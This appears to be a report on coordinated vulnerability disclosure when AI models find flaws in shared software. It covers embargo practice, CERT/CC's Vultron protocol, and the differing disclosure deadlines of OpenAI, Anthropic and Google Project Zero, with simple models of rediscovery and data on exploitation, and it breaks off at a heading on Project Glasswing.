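# Coordinated disclosure between AI developers and platform providers when AI models find flaws in shared infrastructure

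## How vulnerability disclosure works when many companies share the software

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) is the practice of reporting a security flaw privately to those who can fix it and publishing it later, at an agreed or announced time. Human researchers developed it around flaws they found slowly and usually one at a time. AI models now find serious flaws in software, firmware and cryptography on which thousands of companies depend, and the companies that build or use those models have to decide whom to tell, in what order, and how long to keep each flaw secret. Much of the difficulty in these decisions predates AI and comes from companies building their products out of the same parts.

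### Basic terms

*The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* defines a vulnerability, roughly, as any condition or behaviour of a system that lets someone break its security policy, written or unwritten. The guide was published by the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which has coordinated the disclosure of software flaws since 1988. An exploit is an input or program that takes advantage of a vulnerability, and a patch is a code change that removes the vulnerability.

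Most publicly known vulnerabilities have a CVE identifier, a number in a public catalogue. For example, CVE-2014-0160 is Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL. A vendor (the company that ships the affected product and must fix it) reserves a number once it has accepted a report, and the record becomes public later. The time between reservation and publication is a lower bound on how long the flaw stayed secret after discovery, and *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) relies on this measure. The record often includes a severity score, usually on the CVSS scale from 0 to 10, where 7 to 8.9 is High and 9 or above is Critical. The score describes the flaw in general, but a particular company's exposure depends on where and how it runs the software.

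### One flaw, from discovery to publication

Quillzip, an invented example, is an open-source library that unpacks compressed files. Web servers, backup products, phones and home routers contain copies of it. A researcher runs an AI model over the code, and its output indicates that a malformed file can corrupt the library's memory.

The researcher, now the finder, first has to check that the flaw is real. AI models and older scanning tools both produce plausible reports of flaws that do not exist, so the finder builds a harmless test file and confirms that it triggers the fault in an unmodified copy of Quillzip.

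On day 0 the finder sends a private report to the maintainers, the small team responsible for the library. The report includes the test file and says how long the finder will wait before going public, here 90 days. This period is called the disclosure window. Announcing the flaw immediately would warn users, but they would have no fix to install. CERT/CC cautions in its guide that a public notice without a remedy can give attackers the advantage until a fix is available.

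The maintainers reproduce the fault, rank it against their other work, reserve a CVE identifier and write a fix. They have to write the fix in private, because anyone can read an open-source project's working repository. OpenSSF's *Guide to implementing a coordinated vulnerability disclosure process for open source projects* recommends that maintainers set up private patch development, a channel for reports and a list of parties to notify under embargo. The finder then tests the fix, which is worthwhile because fixes can be incomplete. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI vulnerability research with authors at the US standards institute NIST, cites Li and Paxson's 2017 study of 4,080 security fixes, about 7% of which failed to remove the vulnerability completely.

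By day 50 the fix is ready, and the maintainers send advance notice to Linux distributors and service providers. CNCF, a foundation that hosts cloud software projects, has a template for this message called *Notice of Embargo*. It has room for a short summary, the CVE identifier, the affected versions and the severity, and it includes a reminder that recipients have agreed to the project's embargo policy. During an embargo, those who know of the flaw keep it secret and do not ship visible fixes. They all prepare to release on the same date, day 57. If the details leak earlier, Red Hat, which sells a Linux distribution, considers the embargo broken and publishes at once so that its customers know the risk.

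On day 57 the maintainers release the new version with a brief advisory, and the distributors ship their updated packages. The finder withholds the full technical account until day 87 to give users 30 days to update. Many will not have updated by then. Kotzias and colleagues found in 2019 that companies can take more than six months to patch client software on 90% of their machines.

### What changes when the component is shared

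Quillzip's maintainers can write the fix, but they can't install it on anyone's servers or phones. Each downstream company that ships the library has to take the new version, test it inside its own product and release it. CERT/CC's *Multiparty CVD* describes how this historically worked for a library inside Android. The library's developer wrote the fix, Google incorporated it, the phone manufacturer updated its custom build, and the network carrier tested that build before customers received it. Each extra step makes the fix less likely to arrive promptly, or at all.

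A single team can write the fix for Quillzip. If the mistake were in the specification of the file format instead, every company that had written its own unpacking code from that specification would need its own fix, and each might have customers further down the chain. Such cases are rare. CERT/CC counts the 2002 flaws in SNMP, a protocol for managing network equipment, among the most complex cases it has coordinated.

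The companies downstream also work at very different speeds. A cloud company that controls its own servers may update them within days, while a router manufacturer may need months to produce new firmware and may have no way to install it automatically. Releasing the fix when the cloud company is ready leaves the router manufacturer exposed, but waiting for the manufacturer forces everyone else to hold back a finished fix.

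Telling more companies early would help with this, but each additional company could also leak the flaw. Suppose each recipient has a 1% chance of leaking it during the embargo, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak is then about 10% with ten recipients, 40% with fifty, and 63% with a hundred. The real probabilities are unknown, surely vary between companies, and rise with longer embargoes.

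Experienced practitioners disagree about how widely to share a vulnerability report. Google Project Zero (2019), a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, by default refuses requests to share its reports with affected third parties. The team says it has seen such sharing lead to leaks, slower patch releases and inconsistent decisions about whom to include. CERT/CC accepts a vendors-only rule for simple cases, where one vendor can deal directly with the companies downstream of it. But it argues in *Adding Participants to an Embargoed Case* that the rule is inadequate when a flaw cuts across industries or affects critical infrastructure, or when the people who best understand the consequences don't work for the vendors. The Quillzip flaw looks more like CERT/CC's hard case than its simple one, though that alone does not settle which companies should be included.

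### CERT/CC and the Vultron protocol

When a case has many participants, keeping them all informed becomes a problem. CERT/CC points out that N parties form N(N−1)/2 pairs, so ten parties have 45 possible lines of communication and fifty have 1,225. With a coordinator, a neutral body that passes reports between finders and affected parties, each party needs only one line. CERT/CC has long played this role, and it can also look for affected vendors that the finder has never heard of and settle disputes over dates. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* sets a default of publishing 45 days after the initial report, whether or not a patch exists, with exceptions for unusual circumstances.

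In 2022 CERT/CC published Vultron, a protocol that describes multi-party disclosure precisely enough for software to help run it. CERT/CC's *Vultron Process Models* describes the protocol's three connected parts, each a list of states and the permitted moves between them. The first tracks whether each participant has received the report, judged it valid or invalid, accepted or deferred the work, and closed the file. The second tracks the embargo, which participants can propose, accept, reject, revise and terminate.

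The third part records the state of the case, and it shows most clearly why shared software is difficult. Each vendor is at one of four stages: unaware of the flaw, aware of it, fix ready, or fix deployed. The state also includes three yes-or-no facts: whether the public knows of the flaw, whether an exploit is public, and whether anyone has observed attacks. These facts can combine in eight ways, so each vendor can be in any of 32 situations. In a case with twenty vendors, each progresses through the stages separately, but all share the same public facts. If one vendor reveals the flaw, it becomes public for the other nineteen too, whatever stage they have reached.

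Participants may propose or accept an embargo as long as the vulnerability is not public, no exploit is public, and no attacks have been observed. If a fix is complete but nobody has released or deployed it, CERT/CC's *Negotiating Embargoes* calls for a brief embargo, used only to prepare publication or deployment. When participants propose different end dates, the earliest takes effect and they can then negotiate an extension, on the reasoning that a short embargo is better than none.

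A newcomer must accept the existing embargo before seeing the report. So if a vendor's policy is to publish within seven days and the embargo has three weeks left, the other participants may wait two weeks before telling that vendor. Embargoes are not legally binding. CERT/CC's *Embargo Management Process Model* defines an embargo as an informal agreement, distinct from a non-disclosure contract. Almost the only penalty in the protocol for breaking one is that others may decline to work with the offender next time.

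### Why a patch gives the flaw away

An embargo has to cover fixes as well as descriptions, because a patch shows where the flaw was. Anyone can compare the old version of Quillzip with the new one, see that the maintainers added a check on a field's size, and work out what happens without it. Withholding the source code slows this down, but attackers also analyse compiled programs. Google Project Zero regards a public source code patch as "usually equivalent to a public disclosure", even when it isn't labelled as a security change.

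Once a fix for shared software is visible, attackers can use it to target products that don't have it yet, and some companies take much longer than others to ship it. If the router manufacturer ships its Quillzip update on day 150, attackers will have had 93 days to study the day 57 release while the routers remained vulnerable. Willis (2025), writing for Project Zero, calls the delay before an upstream fix reaches downstream products the "upstream patch gap" and says that it considerably lengthens the life of flaws in components such as chipsets and their drivers.

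Platform providers, the companies that host, distribute or protect other people's systems, can sometimes protect customers during that gap. A content-delivery company, for instance, passes its customers' incoming web traffic through its own machines. If exploiting the Quillzip flaw requires a recognisable kind of malformed file, the company can block such files before they reach a server that still runs the old version. A hosting company may be able to change a risky setting on all its machines at once. These measures, called mitigations, reduce the danger until the owner installs the patch. The international standards report on multi-party disclosure lists "mitigating" vendors as a separate category, according to the scope reproduced by BSI, the British standards body.

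There is a decent case for telling such companies early, since one of them can protect a very large number of systems. However, a filter may miss a variant of the attack or block legitimate traffic, and it can't protect a phone or router whose traffic never passes through the provider. A filter in place before the release date may also give an observant attacker a hint about the flaw.

### Where the 90 days come from

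*Do (Not) Tell Me About My Insecurities* (2026) recounts that before coordinated disclosure became common, people who found flaws told either only the affected party or everyone. For more than a decade, Google's researchers let vendors choose the publication date, and found that many fixes took over six months and some never came. So when Google's Project Zero began work in 2014, it gave every vendor 90 days. Google (2015) called this deadline "middle-of-the-road" compared with CERT's 45 days, Yahoo's 90 and the 120 of the Zero Day Initiative, a vulnerability-reporting programme. In January 2015 Project Zero published a Microsoft flaw two days before Microsoft's fix, leading to one of the disputes covered in eWeek's *Software Flaw Disclosure Deadlines Raise Vendor-Researcher Tensions*. The following month Google added a 14-day grace period for vendors with a scheduled patch and began applying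 the 90-day deadline across the company. In 2021 Project Zero began waiting 30 days after a timely fix before publishing details, and since July 2025 it has announced the existence of each report, without technical details, within about a week. By that month vendors had fixed 95.5% of the 2,131 flaws in its records before disclosure. AI developers have since written disclosure rules with their own schedules.

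### What AI alters

The volume of findings has changed most visibly. Lbath and colleagues counted 89,749 CVE records published from January to October 2026, against 39,638 in the same months of 2025. It is uncertain how much of this rise is due to AI. Only 2,290 of the 2026 records name an AI system as the finder, but most name no tool at all. More reports do not automatically lead to more fixes. In the programmes that Lbath and colleagues compared, outside maintainers had fixed only 5 to 26% of reports sent in bulk, against 58 to 94% of reports that finders had selected with care. The programmes differ in their targets and in the age of their reports, so how the reports were sent cannot explain the whole difference. Still, a team the size of Quillzip's can much more easily handle one good report in 57 days than two hundred reports.

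AI also makes it faster to turn a patch into an exploit. Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted Anthropic model, wrote exploits for browser engines from public patches within hours. GLM 5.3, a model whose weights anyone can download, developed attacks against six Firefox releases using only what was public at the time of each. Tom's Hardware reports a practitioner's account of using AI to turn a patch for React, a common web framework, into an exploit in 30 minutes. Recorded exploitation has not sped up to match. Among flaws that the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed as exploited within 90 days of their CVE record, the median delay has stayed between 2 and 5 days every year since 2022. Lbath and colleagues offer two explanations, and there is not yet enough evidence in the records to distinguish them: defenders may have absorbed more findings, and more severe ones, without slowing down, or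 attackers may not yet be using these systems at scale or in ways that the catalogues pick up. If attackers have not started, a company that takes months to ship a fix is poorly prepared for them to do so.

Rediscovery, when a second party independently finds the same flaw, matters most for embargoes, because secrecy among the participants does little good once an outsider has the flaw too. Ablon and Bogart of the RAND Corporation estimated in 2017 that others rediscover about 5.7% of privately held flaws in a year. At a constant rate, about 1.4% would be rediscovered within 90 days, which is low enough to ignore in most cases. If the yearly figure were 50%, the 90-day figure would be about 16%.

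Nobody has a good current estimate of the yearly figure, but two tests from 2026 suggest that it has risen. In *HoF-Bench*, Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) gave ten inexpensive models source code containing 95 flaws that the AI system of their own security firm, AISLE, had found earlier. The best model found 65 of them over four passes. The test directed the models to the relevant files, which helps a lot. The median model found 81% of the flaws in JavaScript code but only 31% of those in C, the language of much shared infrastructure. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) covers six flaws linked to Mythos Preview. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 5 of 18 attempts, and two other models succeeded in 1 and 0. Both tests measure whether a model can find a particular flaw again when someone points it at the right place. How often people independently find the same flaw in practice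 also depends on how many of them are looking, and where. In October 2026, for example, three parties reported the same PHP flaw within six weeks.

Some maintainers have changed their rules because they assume that independent finders now often discover the same flaw. Linux maintainers ask finders to treat any bug found with a language model as public. CPANSec (2026), the security group for the main archive of Perl libraries, cut its default embargo from 28 days to 14, arguing that long embargoes have become riskier and that users need timely information whether or not a fix exists. The shorter embargo leaves outsiders less time to find the flaw while it is still secret, but it also gives every downstream company two fewer weeks to prepare.

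## The reporting rules of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have each published rules for reporting flaws they find in other people's software. All three first report a flaw privately to the maintainer or vendor, and they differ mainly over who decides when it becomes public. OpenAI normally lets the recipient decide. Anthropic sets a deadline and lists the circumstances in which it will change it. Google's Project Zero also sets a deadline, and since 13 November 2026 it has applied that deadline whether or not a fix exists. Three days after Google's change, Anthropic announced that it would cut its deadline for serious flaws from 90 days to 30.

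### OpenAI leaves the date open

OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) introduced the policy on 9 June 2025. The company expected its models to find more bugs, and more complex ones, which maintainers might need longer to fix properly. It therefore left its timelines "open-ended by default" but kept the right to publish when it saw a public interest. Google and Anthropic have since argued instead that deadlines should get earlier as AI gets better at finding bugs.

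OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (22 September 2025) is the fuller text. It covers flaws in open-source and commercial software that OpenAI finds through automated or manual code review, and flaws its staff notice while using other companies' products. OpenAI first validates each finding. Its reports typically give the impact and the affected versions, with steps to reproduce the fault where possible. Before a report goes out, a security engineer checks it if AI found the flaw, or a second engineer does if a human engineer found it. OpenAI generally follows the recipient's reporting procedure. It prefers a security email address or GitHub's private reporting feature, avoids public bug trackers by default, and generally stays out of bug bounty programmes, which pay finders for reports.

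A member of OpenAI's disclosure team also checks whether OpenAI uses the affected product and, if so, brings in the appropriate internal teams. This is sensible, but it means that OpenAI can start protecting itself while most other users are still unaware of the flaw. Google Project Zero has a stricter rule about its own company. It says that only its members and a few engineers working within the team typically see its reports before publication, unless the flaw is in a Google product. Google's cloud business and its customers therefore normally get no advance notice from Project Zero.

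OpenAI usually publishes a flaw only with the recipient's explicit consent. It may publish without consent if there is credible evidence of active exploitation, or if the recipient is unreachable or unresponsive, seems unlikely to act, or has not acted diligently. It may also do so if the law requires it, if timelines shift, if there is a serious disagreement about severity or patching, or if it considers publication essential to protect the rights, safety, security or property of OpenAI, its users, third parties or the public. Instead of publishing, OpenAI may tell a smaller group that includes national response teams and the US agency CISA.

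These exceptions are broad, and OpenAI reserves the right to depart from the policy altogether. A maintainer who needs 57 days will probably get them but has no guarantee, and downstream companies have no date to plan around. OpenAI's diligence clause is its main protection against the long delays that Google's researchers faced when they let vendors choose the date. OpenAI alone decides when to use that clause.

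### Anthropic sets shorter deadlines and leaves room to move them

Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* covers flaws the company finds in open-source software, and in closed-source software it is authorised to test. A human security researcher generally reviews and confirms each finding before Anthropic sends it. Anthropic labels reports that began with an AI model. If it has the source code and its tools have produced a candidate patch, it includes the patch and says where it came from.

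Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announced the new deadlines on 16 November.

| | Reports sent before 1 January 2027 | Reports sent from 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical and high-severity flaws | 90 days | 30 days |
| All other flaws | 90 days | 45 days |
| Flaws under active exploitation | 7 days | 7 days |
| Escalation to a coordinator if nobody replies | After 30 days | After 15 days |
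| Full technical details | 45 days after a patch | 30 days after a patch |

Because of the start date, a serious flaw that Anthropic reports on 1 January 2027 has an earlier deadline (31 January) than one it reports the day before (31 March).

If a patch comes out before the deadline, Anthropic aims to disclose the flaw at that point and generally waits another 30 days before publishing full technical details. It may shorten that wait if the details are already circulating or would help defenders stop attacks in progress. It may extend the wait if the patch is unusually hard to deploy or the flaw affects an unusually large number of systems. Flaws in shared infrastructure would often affect that many systems, so the wait may exceed 30 days in the cases most relevant to this report.

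Maintainers can also get more time to write the fix. Anthropic may grant 14 extra days on request to a maintainer who is making progress as the deadline approaches, and 7 extra days when attackers are already exploiting the flaw. Anthropic says it will work out a timeline with the vendor for critical infrastructure and other software that is hard to deploy, and for flaws that require a change to a technical specification. If nobody answers the first report within 15 days, it aims to bring in an outside coordinator and then publishes when the original deadline expires.

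Severity now affects the date, so maintainers and Anthropic may disagree about ratings. Rating a flaw medium instead of high adds 15 days. Anthropic generally defers to the maintainer's rating, with exceptions such as when there is credible evidence of exploitation, in which case the seven-day target applies whatever the rating. A maintainer under pressure could therefore gain time by rating a flaw lower, though a low public rating would also give downstream companies less reason to act quickly.

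One Anthropic clause covers ecosystem-wide patterns, the company's term for findings that affect many projects at once. Anthropic aims to notify the affected parties and give every maintainer the information and support needed to respond before such a finding becomes public. It does not specify a number of days or define "affected parties", which could include cloud and hosting companies or mean only the maintainers of the affected code.

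Before sending one project a large volume of findings, Anthropic also tries to agree on a reporting pace that the maintainers can sustain, though actively exploited flaws are exempt. Pacing can leave flaws unfixed for longer than the headline deadlines suggest, because the 30 days start with the report, not the discovery. If Anthropic found 60 flaws in Quillzip, the invented compression library, and the maintainers could take five a week, the last five would wait 11 weeks before their 30 days began. Meanwhile, someone else could find them, and nobody would be working on a fix.

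Anthropic has not yet published some high- and critical-severity reports that it sent to maintainers more than 90 days ago, although the old deadline has passed. It is giving those maintainers 30 more days, after which it will put the reports on its public dashboard. Zorz (2026) observes in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* that these flaws have outlasted a deadline three times as long as the new one. The unpublished reports also show that Anthropic did not always publish on the day its policy named.

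The new deadlines leave out findings that no human has reviewed. In October 2026 Anthropic launched a free service called OSS Scanner. It sends unreviewed AI reports to open-source projects that opt in, according to *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* (Kovacs, 2026). Zorz notes that Anthropic has not said which deadline applies to those findings. The omission may not matter much while few projects take part, but if most AI findings eventually arrive this way, the published deadlines will cover only a minority of them.

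### Google publishes on a fixed day

Under Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, which applied until November 2026, if a vendor patched a flaw on day 47, Project Zero waited 30 days and published the details on day 77. If the vendor patched on day 83, Project Zero published them on day 113.

The team's early public notices, which it began as a trial in July 2025, name the vendor or open-source project, the affected product, the report date and the deadline. They leave out anything the team thinks would materially help someone find the flaw. Willis presented them as a way to shorten the upstream patch gap, since downstream companies could see that a component they used had a fix coming and could ask its developer about it. Google also included reports from Big Sleep, an AI bug-finding project run by Google DeepMind and Project Zero, in the trial and gave them a separate public tracker. Willis accepted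 that vendors with no downstream companies would get unwelcome attention and no benefit, but said they accounted for a minority of Project Zero's reports.

Under this arrangement, the router manufacturer that ships Quillzip would learn in the first week that a flaw existed and when the details would appear, but not what to fix. Attackers would see the same notice. Willis argued in 2025 that it would not help them, and knowing only that a large product has some flaw is indeed almost useless. But some notices are narrower, such as one from October 2026 that names libhevc, a single video-decoding library. Attackers can use such a notice to decide where to point an AI model, so naming a small library may now help them more than it did when the trial began.

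The notices also let outsiders check whether Google treats itself like everyone else. Ian McKellar, a reader commenting on Schneier on Security's *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025), objected that Google benefits when its publications reduce confidence in competitors' products, and that Project Zero's credibility depends on holding Google to the same standard. On 3 November 2026, Project Zero's *reporting transparency* listed six reports from that year whose deadlines had passed without a fix. Five of them concerned Google's own Android and Pixel products, so Google is evidently willing to list its own failures.

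Ten days later Project Zero replaced the 90+30 rule with a policy called "Full X" (Silvanovich, 2026, *Policy and Disclosure*). The team now publishes a flaw X days after reporting it. X is currently 90, and will fall to 60 on 2 February 2027 and to 30 on 3 January 2028. Project Zero also dropped the 30-day wait after a patch and the 14-day grace period.

Silvanovich gives two reasons for removing these allowances. First, attackers can now work out a flaw from its patch so quickly that she treats the delay as zero, which she calls "a reasonable, though imperfect, model". On that assumption, withholding the details for a month after the patch protects nobody and may give users a false sense of secrecy. Second, the allowances add administrative work. Project Zero often had to exchange several messages with a vendor to agree on whether a flaw counted as fixed, and it now finds several flaws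 a week in targets where it once found a few a year. It will still track fixes, but they no longer affect the disclosure date.

Three exceptions remain. Flaws that attackers are already exploiting fall under a separate Google rule with a seven-day deadline. Project Zero may publish early if others have already made the details public, and will if the vendor asks. The team will also continue to make rare exceptions for hardware. By July 2025 it had extended 10 of 2,103 deadlines, including one of 216 days for Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in processor design.

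The fixed date rewards vendors that patch quickly. Under the old rule, users had 30 days to install any timely patch before the details appeared. Under Full 90, a patch on day 47 leaves them 43 days, and a patch on day 83 leaves only 7. But when a chip manufacturer is slow to patch, the phone companies downstream have less time before the details appear.

Project Zero also disagrees with Anthropic about whether severity should affect deadlines. Silvanovich argues that a flaw's severity affects the harm it can do but not the chance that attackers will find it, and so ignores severity when setting dates. Anthropic gives the worst flaws the shortest deadline. Expected harm depends on damage as well as probability, which is a good reason to fix the worst flaws first. But these flaws are also the most dangerous to publish unfixed, so how well Anthropic's rule works depends on whether the deadline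 produces a fix.

### The Quillzip flaw under each policy

Quillzip's maintainers released their fix 57 days after the report. Suppose everyone rates the flaw as high severity, nobody is exploiting it, and the maintainers would work no faster under a shorter deadline.

| Policy | Details first become public | Compared with the fix |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | When the maintainers consent | Probably the same day or later |
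| Anthropic, reports before 2027 | Day 57, full account on day 102 | Same day |
| Anthropic, reports from 2027 | Day 30, or day 44 with an extension | 27 or 13 days before |
| Project Zero, 90+30 | Day 87 | 30 days after |
| Project Zero, Full 90 | Day 90 | 33 days after |
| Project Zero, Full 60 | Day 60 | 3 days after |
| Project Zero, Full 30 | Day 30 | 27 days before |

With a medium rating and an extension, the fix would arrive before Anthropic's deadline of day 59. Anthropic might also allow more time because so many products contain the library.

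None of the three policies gives platform providers a right to advance notice. OpenAI can tell response teams and government bodies, which may pass the information on. Anthropic escalates to a coordinator when a maintainer does not reply, and its clause on ecosystem-wide patterns might cover a cloud company. Project Zero normally gives affected third parties only the public notice. A content-delivery company could not write a filter from that notice, because it contains no detail beyond the fact that Quillzip has a flaw. Under all three policies, whether such a company hears in time depends largely on the maintainers' notification list or a separate arrangement with the finder.

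### The argument from rediscovery

Anthropic justifies its shorter deadlines by arguing that older disclosure rules made two assumptions that no longer hold, namely that fixes arrive at human speed and that a second party is unlikely to find the same flaw. It reports seeing more rediscovery as models improve, but gives no rate. A few individual cases are known, such as a server firmware flaw that both Google and Anthropic found, but they are too few to establish a rate.

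A simple model shows how much that missing number matters. Suppose others rediscover a flaw at a constant rate, and let m be the mean number of days until the first rediscovery. The chance that the flaw is still secret after T days is then exp(−T/m). The first row below converts Ablon and Bogart's 2017 estimate of 5.7% a year. The other rows only illustrate the formula and are not estimates of real rediscovery.

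| Mean time to rediscovery | Still secret after 30 days | 45 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 17 years (5.7% a year) | 99.5% | 99.3% | 99.0% | 98.6% |
| 180 days | 85% | 78% | 72% | 61% |
| 30 days | 37% | 22% | 14% | 5% |

At the 2017 rate, cutting the window from 90 days to 30 raises the chance of keeping the flaw secret by less than one percentage point, which would hardly justify the trouble. If the mean time to rediscovery is 180 days, the chance rises by 24 points. The gain is largest, about 38 points, when the mean is around 55 days. With a mean of 30 days, the gain is 32 points, but at that rate or faster, someone else will probably find the flaw even before the 30-day deadline.

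Anthropic's argument therefore holds only if rediscovery has become much more common than it was in 2017. A mean time to rediscovery of 180 days would imply that others rediscover 87% of flaws within a year. That seems plausible for flaws that a cheap model can find in popular code, but much less so for flaws that took a restricted model and a lot of computing time to find.

The model's weakest assumption is that the rate of rediscovery is constant. Easy flaws will tend to be rediscovered early, so those still secret after a month will tend to be harder to find. The rate may also jump when a company releases a new AI model and many people run it over the same code in the same week. The model also counts every rediscovery as a loss of secrecy, although a second finder who reports the flaw privately does no harm. Rediscovery defeats the purpose of the embargo only when the finder would use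 the flaw in an attack or publish it carelessly, and nobody has good data on how common that is.

### Whether fixes can arrive sooner

One objection to a shorter window is that it helps only if fixes also come faster. If the fix still takes 57 days, publishing the flaw on day 30 gives attackers 27 days to exploit it.

The same model gives a rough estimate of this if we assume that anyone who rediscovers the flaw is an attacker and that attackers can use it as soon as it is public. If secrecy can last at most S days and the fix arrives on day F, attackers can be expected to know of the flaw for F − m(1 − exp(−S/m)) days before a fix exists.

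If rediscovery takes 180 days on average, keeping the Quillzip flaw secret until its fix on day 57 gives about 8 days of expected exposure. Publishing on day 30 without speeding up the fix raises this to 29 days, and the fix would have to arrive by about day 36 to bring it back down to 8. If rediscovery takes 30 days on average, expected exposure is 31 days under the longer embargo and 38 days with publication on day 30. In that case, a fix by day 50 would offset the effect of publishing early.

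So the objection is strongest when rediscovery is slow. When rediscovery is fast, the embargo protects users only briefly, so a slightly faster fix makes up for ending it early. This calculation leaves out the steps that platform providers and users can take to protect themselves once a flaw is published, before a fix exists. It also leaves out the time users take to install the fix, which a disclosure deadline can do little to shorten.

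Project Zero's public list gives a rough measure of how quickly vendors currently fix flaws. By 3 November 2026, 84 of that year's reports were at least 30 days old, and vendors had fixed 18 (21%) within 30 days. Of the 74 that were at least 60 days old, they had fixed 32 (43%) within 60 days, and of the 46 that were at least 90 days old, they had fixed 37 (80%) within 90 days. These shares may be slightly too high, because the team moves a report into the same table when a vendor declines to fix it. They also don't show how quickly fixes reached users. Project Zero knew when the fix first reached a user's device in only 11 of the 57 cases in that table.

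At 2026 patching speeds, a 30-day deadline would have meant publishing about four in five of these flaws without a fix. This undermines the defence of deadlines that Google Project Zero gave before the new policy. Project Zero argued that publishing unfixed flaws did little to help attackers, partly because few were published and partly because turning one of its reports into a working attack took a lot of skilled work. A 30-day deadline could make publishing unfixed flaws common, and AI models are reducing the skilled work needed to exploit them.

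Vendors appear able to speed up. Of the 38 reports from June to December 2025 with a usable entry in Project Zero's *reporting transparency 2025*, vendors fixed 3 (8%) within 30 days and 10 (26%) within 60, well below the shares for 2026. Some of the improvement comes from a different mix of products. The 2026 list includes FreeType, a font library whose maintainers dealt with each of four reports within four days, and the earlier list has no comparable project. But Microsoft, which appears in both lists, took between 75 and 103 days to fix each of 12 Windows flaws from 2025, and 8 and 19 days for the two from 2026 that it has fixed. These are only two cases, but a vendor whose fixes cluster around a 90-day deadline may be timing its work to the deadline, in which case a shorter one would lead to earlier fixes.

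When Google asked vendors for their views, they made a more careful version of the objection, worrying that an immediate cut would expose users while companies were still improving their processes. They also thought that staff might fix a flaw with a strict deadline before a more severe flaw that lacked one, and that companies unable to meet the deadline might stop trying. Silvanovich cites these concerns as the reason for lowering the deadline in two steps over 14 months. Anthropic is cutting its deadline for serious flaws from 90 days to 30 in one step, with about six weeks' notice, although it softens the change by allowing extensions, which Google's new policy mostly rules out.

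Anthropic replies that AI can also speed up the fixing. It will continue to send practical guidance with each report, include a patch or mitigation where possible, and agree on a pace before sending large batches. Maintainers of critical projects can apply for the free scanning service, and eligible ones can apply for six months of free access to Claude. This answers part of the objection, because a correct patch saves a small team the work of writing one. The maintainers still have to check that the patch is complete and does not break anything, and downstream companies have to test and ship the result. A shortage of maintainers' time would delay all of these steps.

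The available figures suggest that far more flaws have been found than fixed. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026), Anthropic had identified 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects by late November and could confirm patches for 629 of them, about 12%. This is not a failure rate, because many of the findings may be recent or not yet reported by Anthropic. But it does mean that Anthropic is shortening its deadlines before showing that maintainers can keep up. Google's slower schedule seems safer for flaws that outsiders are unlikely to find, while Anthropic's makes more sense for flaws that any good model would find within weeks. Neither company sorts its reports this way, perhaps because nobody can yet reliably tell the two kinds apart.

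### Google's data on discovery and exploitation

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), published on 30 September, bears on how attackers get the flaws they exploit. The group, which tracks attackers for Google, counted the flaws disclosed and exploited each month from January to August 2026 and compared the exploited ones with its figures for 2025. It also identified flaws that AI had probably discovered, and used its own risk ratings instead of CVSS scores.

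Monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that the group counted 141 exploited flaws in those eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The monthly average rose from 10.5 to about 18. Most of the growth came from n-days, flaws that already have a public description and a patch when attackers use them. Zero-days are flaws that attackers exploit before the vendor knows about them or has a fix. Mascellino (2026), in *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*, reports that these rose from 8 a month to 11, though there were 22 in August alone.

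If an attacker rediscovered a flaw during an embargo and exploited it, the flaw would normally be counted as a zero-day. The modest rise in zero-days is therefore only weak evidence that attackers are finding many embargoed flaws. August may be the start of a trend or just a bad month. The growth in n-days fits Silvanovich's argument better, since it suggests that attackers are getting what they need from patches and public descriptions. The group thinks attackers may be using AI to compare software versions and read advisories, but it cannot tell from its counts which tools an attacker used.

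These figures also give some reason to worry about publishing unfixed flaws. In February 2026, BeyondTrust's remote-access software had a serious flaw that an AI agent from Hacktron AI had found on its own. Google saw one group of attackers exploiting it within four days of disclosure and five more groups within seven. Defenders could read the same disclosure, but if Hacktron AI had published it with no fix available, users would have had far fewer ways to respond.

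The group's comparison of AI-found flaws with others is harder to interpret. Half of the flaws it attributed to AI allowed remote code execution, which lets an attacker run programs on someone else's machine, compared with 26% of the rest. It rated 58% of the AI-found flaws as medium risk and 39% as low, compared with 28% and 69% of the others. About 3% of each set fell outside those two ratings, so the difference is between low and medium risk and does not show that AI finds a larger share of the most dangerous flaws. Google attributes much of the difference to researchers pointing their agents at critical infrastructure instead of scanning broadly. It also says that public data undercounts AI discoveries, so AI probably found some of the flaws in the comparison group too.

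The totals also have weaknesses. A handful of vendors, including Oracle and the router company Totolink, account for many of the disclosures, and exploited flaws are counted only if someone notices the attack. Google itself calls the confirmed exploitation of AI-found flaws an early indicator, not an established trend. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* reports that in the security firm VulnCheck's data for the first half of 2026, attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 AI-found flaws, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for flaws in general.

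## Project Glasswing: early access for companies that run infrastructure

Disclosure policies apply after someone finds a flaw, while Project Glasswing, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, helps companies find flaws in their own systems. It gives selected companies access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic would not release to the public because it lacked adequate safeguards against misuse. Rather than only using the model to send reports, Anthropic let these companies run their own searches with it. A company that finds a flaw in its own product can start fixing it without waiting for a report, and fewer people need to know about the flaw before it is fixed.

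### What Anthropic offered

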